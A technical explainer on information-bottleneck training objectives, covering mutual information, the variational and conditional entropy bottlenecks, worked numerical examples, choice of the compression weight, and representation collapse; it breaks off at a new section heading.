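# Information-bottleneck objectives and mutual-information estimation for disentangled, robust representations

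## Mutual information, nuisances and the bottleneck objective

An information bottleneck is a training objective for models that predict a target Y from an input X, such as a person's name from a photograph. The model computes an internal code Z, called a representation, from X and predicts Y from Z alone. The objective favours representations that contain as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about the rest of X, such as the lighting, the background and the camera.

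*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed the bottleneck as a general way to summarise data. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied it to deep neural networks and concluded, "Compression is thus necessary for generalization." *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) trained networks on a computable version of the objective and reported better accuracy and more resistance to adversarial attack. Other researchers have since disputed much of this. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020), a tutorial on the field, calls it an "opinion-splitting topic".

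### Counting information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. Entropy also relates to how many yes-or-no questions it takes to guess a value. Suppose X takes the values a, b, c and d with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A player who asks "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?" needs 1.75 questions on average, which equals the entropy of X in bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after observing Y.

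The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log P(x)/Q(x)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. It is also asymmetric. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that always lands heads. Then KL(Q‖P) is 1 bit, because a fair coin can produce any run of heads, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because a single tail rules out Q.

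Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Equivalently, it is the drop in uncertainty about one variable from seeing the other:

I(X;Y) = KL(p(x,y)‖p(x)p(y)) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If a fair bit is sent down a noisy line that flips it one time in ten, the receiver's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information between input and output is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Relabeling the values of either variable one-to-one does not change it, so it does not depend on how a code is laid out or on how far apart two inputs are, and both facts cause problems later.

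Mutual information can be infinite when the variables are continuous. If X is Gaussian and Z is an exact copy of it, I(X;Z) is infinite, because an exact real number takes infinitely many bits to write down. If Z is instead X plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, I(X;Z) is half a bit. This is why researchers in this field favor noisy encoders.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y at each value of Z, averaged over those values. Conditioning on Z can create dependence between X and Y as well as remove it. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, X and Z are independent fair bits and Y records whether they differ. Y alone gives no information about X, so I(X;Y) is 0, but Y and Z together determine X, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit.

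The data-processing inequality is the formal version of the remark that nobody can get more out of a signal by processing it. If Z depends on Y only through X, then I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X). Pass the bit from the noisy line down a second line with the same fault, and the two together flip it 18% of the time; the information about the original bit falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits, and no cleverness at the far end brings it back. The proof takes one step. The chain rule for mutual information lets one expand I(Y;X,Z) in two orders, which gives

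I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

The second term on the left is zero because Z depends on Y only through X. The last term on the right is the information about the target that the representation has lost. It cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

### Sufficiency, minimality and nuisance

Nearly all the theory assumes the chain Y–X–Z, in which the target and the input have some joint distribution and the encoder produces Z from X alone, possibly with added randomness. As Alemi and colleagues state explicitly, Z cannot depend directly on the labels. A representation is sufficient for Y if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), the maximum the data-processing inequality allows. Sufficiency alone is of little use, since simply copying the input (Z = X) achieves it. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;Z).

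Statisticians already had a similar concept, the minimal sufficient statistic, which is a function of the data that preserves everything relevant and can be computed from any other function that does so. Useful ones are rare. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, notes that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy add that, outside the exponential family of distributions, the size of a sufficient statistic grows with the size of the sample. The bottleneck relaxes the concept by permitting random codes and letting the user trade some sufficiency for compression.

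A minimal representation leaves out nuisances. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as a variable N that affects the input X but is independent of the target Y, so that I(Y;N) = 0. They reject a looser condition, that N adds no information about Y once X is known. When an image determines its label, no variable can add information about the label, so under the looser condition every variable would count as a nuisance, including the label itself. A representation Z is invariant to N if I(Z;N) = 0.

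Their first result is that this vocabulary always applies. For any joint distribution of an input X and a discrete label Y, there is a variable N, independent of Y, and a fixed function f such that

X = f(Y, N)

The proof is constructive and is easiest to follow when X is a single number, such as the amount of ink in a handwritten digit. Let N be a rank, uniform between 0 and 1. Given the label Y and the rank N, f returns the ink value at that rank among all digits with that label. For example, if the label is 8 and N = 0.5, f returns the median ink value for eights. Ranks have the same uniform distribution in every class, so N is independent of the label, but the label and rank together reproduce the ink value exactly. A whole image has many numbers, but mathematically one can recode them as a single number without loss, so the same argument applies.

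The theorem guarantees that some N exists, but N need not correspond to a recognisable factor. For real images, it would combine slant, lighting and stroke width into one uninterpretable number. Because f comes from the distribution of inputs within each class, the decomposition is specific to one set of conditions, and both f and the meaning of N may change under others.

### The objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek started from a problem in compression. A transcript of a speech has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than that of the sound wave, so if only the words matter, one can compress a recording enormously without losing anything relevant. Rate-distortion theory, the existing theory of lossy compression, leaves the choice of what matters to the engineer, who must supply a distortion function that scores how bad each reconstruction error is. Choosing this function amounts to choosing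 the relevant features, and nobody knows the right function for speech. They proposed specifying a second variable, Y, instead, and defining the relevant features as those that predict it. Features that identify the speaker but don't help predict the words are therefore nuisances when Y is the transcript, but relevant when Y is the speaker's identity.

In the form that Alemi and colleagues use, the objective is to choose the encoder that maximises

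I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

where β, a number at or above zero, sets the price of each bit that Z contains about the input. A larger β means more compression, and β has that meaning from here on. The literature is not consistent about this. Tishby and colleagues minimise I(Z;X) − βI(Z;Y), where a larger β means less compression, so that a value in their convention is the reciprocal of the value here. Readers who compare settings across papers need to check which version they are looking at. In the present convention the useful range lies below 1: the data-processing inequality gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X), so from β = 1 upwards no code scores better than a constant that ignores the input.

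As β varies, the best attainable pairs of I(Z;X) and I(Z;Y) trace out a curve. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) shows one for a small Gaussian example, with the region above the curve out of reach of any encoder. Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the optimal code. The probability of giving input x the codeword z is proportional to

p(z) exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))/β)

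Two inputs that imply the same thing about Y therefore get the same encoding, however different they look, and inputs that imply different things are encoded more differently as β shrinks. The KL divergence serves as the missing distortion function, and it follows from the derivation rather than being assumed. The formula is circular, because p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the code, but one can start from a guess and iterate. That works when the variables take finitely many values and their joint distribution is known, and a version exists for Gaussians. It is infeasible for photographs, so Alemi and colleagues turned to variational bounds, which are computable substitutes for the two information terms.

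According to the survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the original choice of mutual information seems to have rested on intuition rather than on a well-posed coding problem. A later justification came from a problem in which X must be compressed so that a receiver can make probabilistic guesses about Y, and the receiver's loss is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the true value. The bottleneck trade-off is the best achievable rate for that problem. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that Witsenhausen and Wyner had studied a close relative of the optimisation in 1975, for an unrelated purpose.

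The compression term has two parts. Apply the chain rule to the chain Y–X–Z again, and

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The first part is information about the target. The second, residual information, is what Z still reveals about the input to someone who already knows the target. (Tishby and Zaslavsky use "residual information" for something else, the relevant information that Z has missed.) Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, objects that the usual objective pulls in two directions on I(Y;Z), since it rewards the quantity in one term and charges for it in the other. Substituting the split shows what this amounts to:

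(1 − β) I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z|Y)

For β below 1, the bottleneck objective therefore already trades off target information against residual information. Fischer's version, which penalises the residual directly, has the same optima after a change of β. The two give different results only when approximations replace the exact quantities.

The best theoretical argument for this approach is that the residual information, I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y), limits how much information Z can carry about nuisances. Achille and Soatto prove that a sufficient Z satisfies I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) for every nuisance N that is independent of Y and reaches Z only through X. The data-processing inequality gives I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X), and the chain rule splits the left side into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Because Y and N are independent, I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y). It follows that I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y), whether or not Z is sufficient.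 Driving the residual to zero therefore removes every such nuisance at once, without the modeller having to list them.

The cap can be loose, though. In the noisy line example, let X be a fair bit and Y the same bit flipped with probability 0.1. Any sufficient Z must determine X, so it contains 1 bit about X and 0.53 bits about Y, which makes a residual of 0.47 bits unavoidable. The natural nuisance is whether a flip occurred, which is independent of X, so Z contains no information about the nuisance despite the residual. Fischer notes that zero residual with full sufficiency cannot be achieved in general, but that common image datasets come close to allowing it because each distinct image has a single label.

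### A two-bit example

Let the input X = (A, B) be two independent fair bits, and let the label be Y = A. The input has 2 bits of entropy, 1 of which is about the label. In the decomposition X = f(Y, N), the nuisance N is B, and f pairs the two bits.

| Representation Z | I(X;Z), bits | I(Y;Z), bits | Residual, bits | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits (Z = X) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
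| The label bit A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The other bit B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Whether A and B differ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the input and keeping only the label bit are both sufficient, so they are equally good for prediction, but only the label bit is minimal. The two have the same objective value at β = 0, and the label bit has the better value for any β strictly between 0 and 1.

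The code in the fourth row records whether A and B differ. It is independent of A and B separately, so testing it for either the label or the nuisance B would find nothing. It still contains a full bit about the input, which becomes apparent once the label is known. Whether the bits differ is itself a nuisance by the definition, and as good a choice of N as B. A test against one named nuisance can therefore miss information that the residual would include.

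### Two senses of disentanglement

"Disentangled" has two meanings in this literature. In the first, a representation separates task-relevant information from nuisances, either by discarding the nuisances or by confining them to their own part of Z. In the second, the coordinates of Z vary independently, ideally with one coordinate for each underlying factor, such as pose, lighting or hair colour. Achille and Soatto measure the second property by total correlation, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the coordinates and the product of their marginal distributions. Total correlation is zero when the coordinates are independent.

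Independence between coordinates and invariance to the nuisance do not imply each other. If the label A and the nuisance B are independent fair bits, Z = (A, B) has zero total correlation but contains the whole nuisance, while Z = (A, A) contains no nuisance but has a total correlation of 1 bit. Independent coordinates also need not match the intended factors, since Z = (A, A XOR B) has zero total correlation too.

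The bottleneck objective addresses only the first sense of disentanglement. Any one-to-one transformation of a code leaves both of the objective's information terms unchanged, so a code with independent coordinates scores the same as a scrambled version of it. Achille and Soatto make the same point about the objective on its own, and derive independence of the coordinates from additional arguments about noise in the network's layers and weights. From here on, "disentanglement" means the separation of task from nuisance unless stated otherwise.

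They also tried to visualise the discarded information. They trained a classifier on 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces, then trained a second network to draw a face from the classifier's representation. With stronger compression, the drawings kept the original's hair colour, sex and expression but had new backgrounds and hairstyles, which illustrates what a nuisance is in practice. However, the experiment applied compression to the network's weights, not directly to Z, and the drawings do not measure I(Z;N), because the second network may have failed to use information that was in Z.

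### Kinds of robustness

Extra information in Z does not hurt a predictor that already ignores it. In the two-bit example, a classifier that receives both bits and ignores B never makes a mistake. Any argument that compression makes a model more reliable must therefore be about learning, from limited data or under changed conditions, and its conclusion depends on the kind of failure.

The mildest test is new data from the same source. Suppose the input has one bit that equals the label and 100 irrelevant bits, and the training set has four examples. About six of the irrelevant bits will match the label on all four by luck, and a learner that relies on one of them will be guessing on a fifth example. Removing irrelevant bits from Z reduces the number of these chance matches. But the encoder has to learn which bits to remove from the same four examples, where the bits that match by luck are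 indistinguishable from the label bit. Whether compression helps therefore depends on the data and the learner. The evidence is either a theorem about the generalisation gap (the difference between a model's loss on new data and on its training data) or a measurement of that gap.

A small I(X;Z) computed on clean images does not show how the encoder will handle corrupted ones, such as blurred or grainy photographs, because they come from a different distribution. If the blur resembles variation in the training images, an encoder that learned to ignore that variation may handle it well. Otherwise, testing the encoder on that specific corruption is nearly the only way to find out.

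Adversarial examples are harder still, because mutual information is an average over ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging slight change within a stated limit. That limit is a distance, and mutual information does not depend on distances. Encrypting every image with a fixed, reversible cipher would leave all the information quantities unchanged but alter which images are close together. Alemi and colleagues offer the intuition that a noisy encoder maps each image to a distribution over codes, so small idiosyncratic changes are less likely to get through the encoder. Fischer suggests that a compressed model gives fragile features less weight, but treats the link to adversarial robustness as a hypothesis for experiments to test. Those experiments need strong attacks, since noise in a model can make an attack fail without removing the weakness.

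Under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training, the definition of a nuisance no longer covers everything the model should ignore. A background that correlates with the label only in the training photographs is informative during training. This makes it a spurious feature rather than a nuisance, so the bound on nuisance information does not cover it. Studies of shift also test whether the model stays accurate and, separately, whether it can flag unfamiliar inputs. Fischer's claims concern flagging, and a model's success at flagging unfamiliar inputs is not evidence that it classifies them accurately.

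The guarantees above are all about the Y in the training set, so if some of those labels are wrong, a representation that is sufficient for them preserves the mistakes. The usual stress test is to replace every label with a random one and see whether the model can still fit them. Fischer regards failure to fit as a minimum requirement for a model that generalises robustly. Achille and Soatto found that when they limited the information in a network's weights, the network changed sharply from memorising random labels to failing to fit them, roughly where their theory predicted. Their limit applies to what the weights record about the training set, which is a different quantity from I(X;Z). A model that fails to fit purely random labels may also still go wrong when one label in five is false and the rest are worth learning.

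## How variational bounds make the bottleneck trainable

For photographs, both information terms in the bottleneck objective depend on unknown distributions. I(Z;Y) requires p(y|z), the true probability of each label given a code. I(Z;X) requires p(z), the distribution of codes averaged over every possible image. Alemi and colleagues' variational information bottleneck (VIB) replaces each unknown distribution with one that a network can evaluate, so that the computable objective never exceeds the true one.

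### Two bounds and a loss

The target term is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and H(Y) does not depend on the model. Let q(y|z) be a classifier, a second network that takes a code and outputs a probability for each label. Write E for the average over inputs, labels and codes. Then

E[−log q(y|z)] = H(Y|Z) + E KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))

The left side is therefore at least H(Y|Z), which gives a lower bound on the target information:

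I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(y|z)]

The cross-entropy E[−log q(y|z)] is the usual training loss for classifiers, so raising the bound is ordinary classifier training, except that the classifier receives a noisy code.

The compression term enters the objective with a minus sign, so it needs an upper bound. Choose a reference distribution r(z) over codes, one with a simple formula, and measure how far each input's codes diverge from it. Splitting log p(z|x)/r(z) into log p(z|x)/p(z) plus log p(z)/r(z), and averaging, gives

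E KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(Z;X) + KL(p(z)‖r(z))

The penalty overstates I(Z;X) by exactly the divergence between the true distribution of codes and the reference. In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) combine the two identities to show that the computable loss matches the true one only when the classifier outputs the true label probabilities and the reference equals the true distribution of codes.

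With both bounds in place and the constant H(Y) dropped, the loss to minimise is

E[−log q(y|z)] + β E KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))

A low penalty guarantees that I(Z;X) is low, but a high penalty may reflect either a lot of information about the input or a badly fitting reference. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues got their best results with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the penalty was roughly 10 to 100 bits. Identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits, and it is impossible to tell from the penalty alone how much of the excess is nuisance information and how much is due to the reference's poor fit.

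The bounds also hold for averages over the true distribution, but training uses averages over a finite set of examples. As Alemi and colleagues lowered β, the code's measured information about the labels kept rising on the training set but not necessarily on the test set.

VIB omits H(Y) from its loss. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) instead subtracts either H(Y) or the average entropy of the classifier's predictions, whichever is smaller. The result is closer to the true objective than VIB's loss, but no closer than VIB's loss with H(Y) restored. The practical difference is in the gradients, because subtracting the predictions' entropy lowers the loss for less confident predictions and so discourages overconfidence.

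### The Gaussian encoder and the reparameterisation trick

The penalty has a closed formula if the encoder and the reference have convenient shapes. Alemi and colleagues use an encoder that outputs a Gaussian for each input, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the code. Their reference is a standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty for one input is then

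½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in nats, summed over the coordinates. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in which case all inputs have the same distribution of codes and Z contains no information.

Training adjusts the encoder by following gradients, and a random draw from the encoder's Gaussian gets in the way, because the draw itself has no derivative with respect to the encoder's parameters. The reparameterisation trick moves the randomness elsewhere. One draws ε from a standard normal and sets

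z = μ(x) + σ(x) ε

The code has the same distribution as before, but ε does not depend on the parameters, and z is now a smooth function of μ and σ. A single draw per example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

In the main MNIST model, an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 units outputs 512 numbers, the means and standard deviations of a 256-dimensional code. The classifier is a single linear layer. A training step encodes a batch of images, draws one ε for each, classifies the resulting codes, adds β times the penalty to the cross-entropy and updates both networks. To make predictions, Alemi and colleagues either use one draw or average the classifier's output over twelve. Without the penalty (β = 0), training drives σ towards zero because noise makes classification harder.

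### A one-dimensional example

Suppose X takes two equally likely values, one for each class, and the encoder maps them to Gaussians with means +1 and −1 and standard deviation 0.5. Against a standard normal, the penalty for either value is

½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) = 0.82 nats

X has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so I(X;Z) must be smaller than the penalty. It is 0.63 nats, slightly below the maximum because the two Gaussians overlap. The remaining 0.19 nats of the penalty are slack, which arises because the distribution of codes has two humps and the reference has one.

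| Reference distribution | Penalty, nats | Quantity bounded | True value, nats | Slack, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.82 | I(X;Z) | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Best single Gaussian (variance 1.25) | 0.80 | I(X;Z) | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Equal mixture of the two class Gaussians | 0.63 | I(X;Z) | 0.63 | 0 |
| One Gaussian per class, selected by the label | 0 | I(X;Z\|Y) | 0 | 0 |

Fitting the width of a single Gaussian reference barely tightens the bound, because the Gaussian has the wrong shape. A reference with two peaks makes the bound tight. The last row shows the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which bounds the residual information instead. Each class here contains only one input, so there is no residual information to penalise.

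The slack is part of the loss, so training changes the encoder to reduce it. Here, as in the two-bit example, the input determines the label, so the best code under the exact objective is Z = Y for every β strictly between 0 and 1. But VIB with a one-dimensional Gaussian code loses label information gradually as β increases. At β of about 0.34, its best code has means of ±0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.45, nearly the same as the code above, and 2.3% of draws fall on the wrong side of zero. On datasets with one clean label per image, then, much of the gradual effect of β comes from the approximation.

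The obvious remedy is a more flexible reference. When comparing VIB with CEB, Fischer gave VIB a learned mixture of 240 Gaussians as its reference, for a code of only four dimensions. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) drops the chosen reference and estimates the terms from the codes in each minibatch. This avoids the mismatch but can lose the guarantee. As Fischer notes, comparing each code with the average encoder over a minibatch gives a lower bound on I(X;Z), and minimizing a lower bound does not ensure that the true value falls.

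### The conditional entropy bottleneck

CEB starts from the split of the objective into target and residual information:

(1 − β) I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z|Y)

Dividing by 1 − β does not change which encoder is best. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, also replace β with a parameter ρ that can take any value, where β = 1/(1 + e^ρ). The objective becomes

I(Y;Z) − e^(−ρ) I(X;Z|Y)

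The target term gets the same bound as in VIB. For the residual, CEB uses a reference q(z|y) for each class:

E KL(p(z|x)‖q(z|y)) = I(X;Z|Y) + E KL(p(z|y)‖q(z|y))

The slack is now the mismatch within each class, averaged over classes. The encoder still receives only the input. During training, the label determines which reference the code is compared with. At test time, the references are needed only if the classifier reuses them.

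Fischer and Alemi turn an existing image classifier into a CEB model with few changes. They remove the final layer, treat the vector f(x) that remains as the mean of a Gaussian code, and add standard normal noise to it. Each class gets one learned vector m_y as the mean of its reference, also with unit variance, and a linear layer classifies the noisy code. The average penalty for an example is then

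½ ‖f(x) − m_y‖²

which is half the squared distance between the example's representation and the centre for its class. In this simplest form, CEB amounts to adding noise near the end of the network and pulling each example towards its class centre. At test time they omit the noise.

*Class-Conditional Compression and Disentanglement* (2019) uses a related bound in which the coordinates of the reference distribution are independent within each class. One practical reason it gives for using a separate reference for each class is that a classifier is easier to build on a mixture of Gaussians than on a single Gaussian.

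### When the CEB bound is tighter

Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation to the bottleneck than VIB because VIB's single reference distribution for all classes bounds the residual loosely. Even if that reference matches p(z) perfectly, the penalty equals I(X;Z), which exceeds the residual by I(Y;Z).

VIB, however, uses its reference to bound I(X;Z), and a perfect match makes that bound exact. It is fairer to compare the two losses on the same scale. Let D_c be the classifier's average divergence from the true label probabilities, D_r the mismatch of VIB's reference, and D_q the average within-class mismatch of CEB's references. For the same encoder and classifier, VIB's bound falls short of the exact objective by D_c + βD_r, and CEB's by (1 − β)D_c + βD_q. CEB's bound is therefore closer whenever D_q is smaller than D_r + D_c.

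This will usually hold with simple references, since the codes of one class tend to form a simpler shape than the codes of all classes together. In the one-dimensional example with an ideal classifier, D_q is 0 and D_r is 0.19. But the two bounds coincide, with D_q equal to D_r + D_c, if VIB's reference is the mixture of CEB's class references and the classifier comes from those same references by Bayes' rule. Fischer derives this matching condition for ρ = 0 and expects VIB to have trouble reaching it, because the labels influence VIB's reference only indirectly, through the encoder. CEB's advantage is thus that a good reference is easier to specify and learn.

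A penalty on the residual alone puts no limit on label information. In the example, the two class means could move arbitrarily far apart without any CEB penalty, provided the references moved with them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, regard this as a gap and add both penalties to the loss, VIB's with weight b₁ and the class-conditional one with weight b₂. They condition on a grouping of the labels, which may be coarser than the labels themselves. If the groups are the labels, the exact version of their objective is

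(1 − b₁) I(Y;Z) − (b₁ + b₂) I(X;Z|Y)

and for b₁ below 1 only the ratio of the two coefficients affects the optimum. The second weight therefore adds no new trade-off between exact quantities. It does change the approximation, because VIB's penalty also keeps the codes as a whole near a fixed location and scale. With coarser groups the objective does change, since the conditional penalty then also covers information that distinguishes labels within a group.

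### Choosing β and ρ

Converting between ρ and β makes published settings comparable. A ρ of 0 corresponds to a β of 0.5, a ρ of 3 to about 0.047, and a ρ of 5 to about 0.007. VIB's best range on MNIST, β from 0.001 to 0.01, corresponds to ρ from 6.9 to 4.6.

Fischer proposes ρ = 0 as the principled target, which gives the residual and the target information equal weight. At this value, a sufficiently powerful model trained on data with one fixed label per input should reach I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y). When the information terms are computed exactly, ρ = 0 is not special for such data, since every β between 0 and 1 has the same optimum. Fischer prefers ρ = 0 because at other values the variational loss contains I(Y;Z) in two forms with different weights, so the two estimates may disagree at the end of training.

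In practice researchers try many values. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 models on CIFAR-10's small photographs, with ρ from −1 to 5, and ten for each design on the larger ImageNet dataset, with ρ from 1 to 10. The best ρ was somewhat above 0 for models of modest size and moved towards 0 as the models grew. Fischer and Alemi chose ρ by accuracy on the clean test images, which slightly inflates the chosen model's clean accuracy. Alemi and colleagues found that their best β lay near the point where averaging over several noise draws stopped improving predictions. They suggested using this point to choose β without held-out data, but did not study the method further.

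The safe range for penalty weights can be narrow. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026), which trains a regression model with several compression penalties, found that a weight of about 0.01 was the most robust choice for its main penalty. At 0.1 or 1, the model was much more sensitive to its other settings. Raising a second penalty's weight to 0.1 made the predictions worse than always guessing the mean, whatever the other settings were.

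### Collapse

Too much compression makes the encoder collapse: it gives every input the same distribution of codes, and the classifier can do no better than guess from the overall label frequencies. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, worked out when this happens. A collapsed code scores zero on I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), so a useful code can beat it only if

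β < I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

for some Z. The threshold is thus the largest share of a code's information that can be about the target. It equals 1 when each input determines its label, and noise in the labels lowers it. If two equally common classes are perfectly recognisable but a fraction p of the labels are flipped at random, the threshold is (1 − 2p)².

Wu and colleagues tested this on MNIST zeros and ones with 20% of the labels flipped, where the formula gives a threshold of 0.36. VIB models learned nothing for β above about 0.31 (3.25 in their paper's inverse convention), and accuracy rose sharply just below that. The formula would give this threshold for 22% noise, and they note that limited model capacity acts like added uncertainty in the labels. In their experiments with heavy noise, the threshold fell as low as 0.002. The formula is also a reason not to use ρ = 0 as a general default,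 because at β = 0.5, a balanced two-class problem with more than about 15% of its labels flipped has no code better than a constant.

For other data, Wu and colleagues show that a single subset of the examples gives a guaranteed lower limit for the threshold. The most important subset is large and confidently labeled, and its label is rare in the rest of the data.

Learning has further thresholds below the first. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, trained VIB models on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and found that accuracy rose in jumps as compression weakened. In their theory, the model learns a new component of the relationship between X and Y at each jump, starting with the strongest. In classification, this means it starts to learn new classes. They conjecture that the number of jumps is at most one less than the number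 of classes. Stronger compression therefore makes a model lose whole distinctions between classes, and overall accuracy may not show which ones.

Collapse also happens where the exact theory rules it out. MNIST's labels are clean, so its threshold is essentially 1, yet the error of Alemi and colleagues' 256-dimensional model rose sharply once β passed roughly 0.01. With a two-dimensional code, predictions were still good at β = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and Alemi report that only the models with ρ of 1 or more trained, and the rest ended at chance. They attribute this to limited capacity. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 network failed at ρ = 0, but the much deeper ResNet-152 could learn there after they switched off weight decay (a separate penalty on large weights) and lowered the learning rate.

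Collapse is partly an optimisation problem. Wu and colleagues prove that a collapsed encoder is a stationary point at every β, so small changes to it do not affect the objective to first order. Early in training the classifier is also nearly useless, so a more informative code raises the penalty at once but reduces the cross-entropy only slightly. A model can therefore collapse and stay collapsed even when a much better solution exists.

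Annealing gets around this by applying the penalty late. Fischer and Alemi begin at ρ = 100, where the penalty's weight is effectively zero, so the network first learns as an ordinary classifier with noise. On ImageNet they bring in the full penalty over 12,000 steps, and their sample code does this by raising the weight e^(−ρ) linearly. On CIFAR-10 they lower ρ to 10 over two epochs (passes through the training set), then to its final value over one more epoch once training passes a threshold of 20%. They found that this made models with low ρ much easier to train, with no apparent harm to final performance. Annealing changes only the route to a solution, so it cannot help when the collapsed code is the true optimum. It also did not help the CIFAR-10 models below ρ = 1.

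### Separating what to learn from how much to keep

Every value of β normally requires a new training run. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian this is unnecessary. The best encoder is a linear map plus standard normal noise, and Tavakoli and Bose point out that the map factors as

A(β) = D(β) W

W depends only on the variances and covariances of the data. It converts X into uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, each of which correlates with at most one direction in Y. D(β) is a list of gains, one for each coordinate. If c is a coordinate's correlation with its partner in Y, its squared gain is

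(c²/β − 1) / (1 − c²)

when β is below c², and zero otherwise. Suppose two coordinates have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5. At β = 0.5 only the stronger one is on, with a squared gain of 3.3, and the code contains 0.72 nats about the input. At β = 0.1 the squared gains are 37 and 2, and the code contains 2.37 nats. The directions are the same at both settings, and only their volume relative to the noise has changed.

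Tavakoli and Bose ask whether the separation holds for other data. They consider learning a representation F(X) without a compression penalty, freezing it, and then training a small compressor and decoder on it for each β. They prove that this loses nothing at any β if F(X) is sufficient for Y. To do so, they take any encoder that acts on X and build one that acts on F(X) by averaging the original over all inputs that share the same F(X). When F(X) is sufficient, the new code has the same joint distribution with the label as the old one, and it cannot contain more information about the input.

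If F is not quite sufficient, the loss depends on the deficit ε = I(X;Y|F(X)), the information about the target that F misses. For finite inputs, the loss at the worst β is at least ε, so sufficiency is also necessary for zero loss at every β. The upper bound on the loss grows roughly with the square root of ε and is loose. For MNIST, with ten classes and an estimated deficit of 0.009 nats, the bound is 0.39 nats.

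Sufficiency is also not enough if the compressor has the wrong form. In their counterexample, X is a pair of random signs, and Y is the product of the two signs, flipped 10% of the time. The product is a sufficient representation. The optimal compressor flips it at random with a probability that depends on β, while a compressor that adds Gaussian noise does strictly worse at every β below 0.64. Gaussian noise is the standard choice in VIB, so the exact result for Gaussian data does not automatically carry over to classifiers.

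Their experiments used four image datasets, with 5,000 training images from each, ten random seeds and eight values of β from 0.005 to 0.5. The frozen representation with separate compressors averaged 65.6% accuracy across the datasets and values of β, against 57.3% for VIB models trained from scratch at each β. It needed about an eighth of the arithmetic and half the time. Most of the accuracy advantage came at strong compression. On CIFAR-10, the frozen representation scored 58.7% and VIB 58.0% at β = 0.005, while at β = 0.5 the frozen representation scored 29.1% and VIB 10.3%, which is roughly chance.

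This is weak evidence that separate training produces better compressed codes. At the same β, the two methods retained different amounts of information, and at equal penalties above about 3 nats, the VIB models had lower cross-entropy. Their predicted confidence also matched their accuracy better on average. Much of the collapse looks like a training failure, because a single VIB network that took β as an extra input and trained across the whole range averaged 45% at β = 0.5, compared with 28% for the separately trained networks.

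The design also limits what the result means for robustness. Tavakoli and Bose give the compressor a frozen representation, the ten class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. Training has already determined which image features the classifier uses, so the compressor can only remove information from its output. The theorem shows that nothing is lost when the distribution is known and F is sufficient. But with limited data, a classifier trained without a penalty may rely on chance correlations or spurious features, and compressing its output afterwards cannot make it learn different features.

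## Objectives that split a representation into task and nuisance parts

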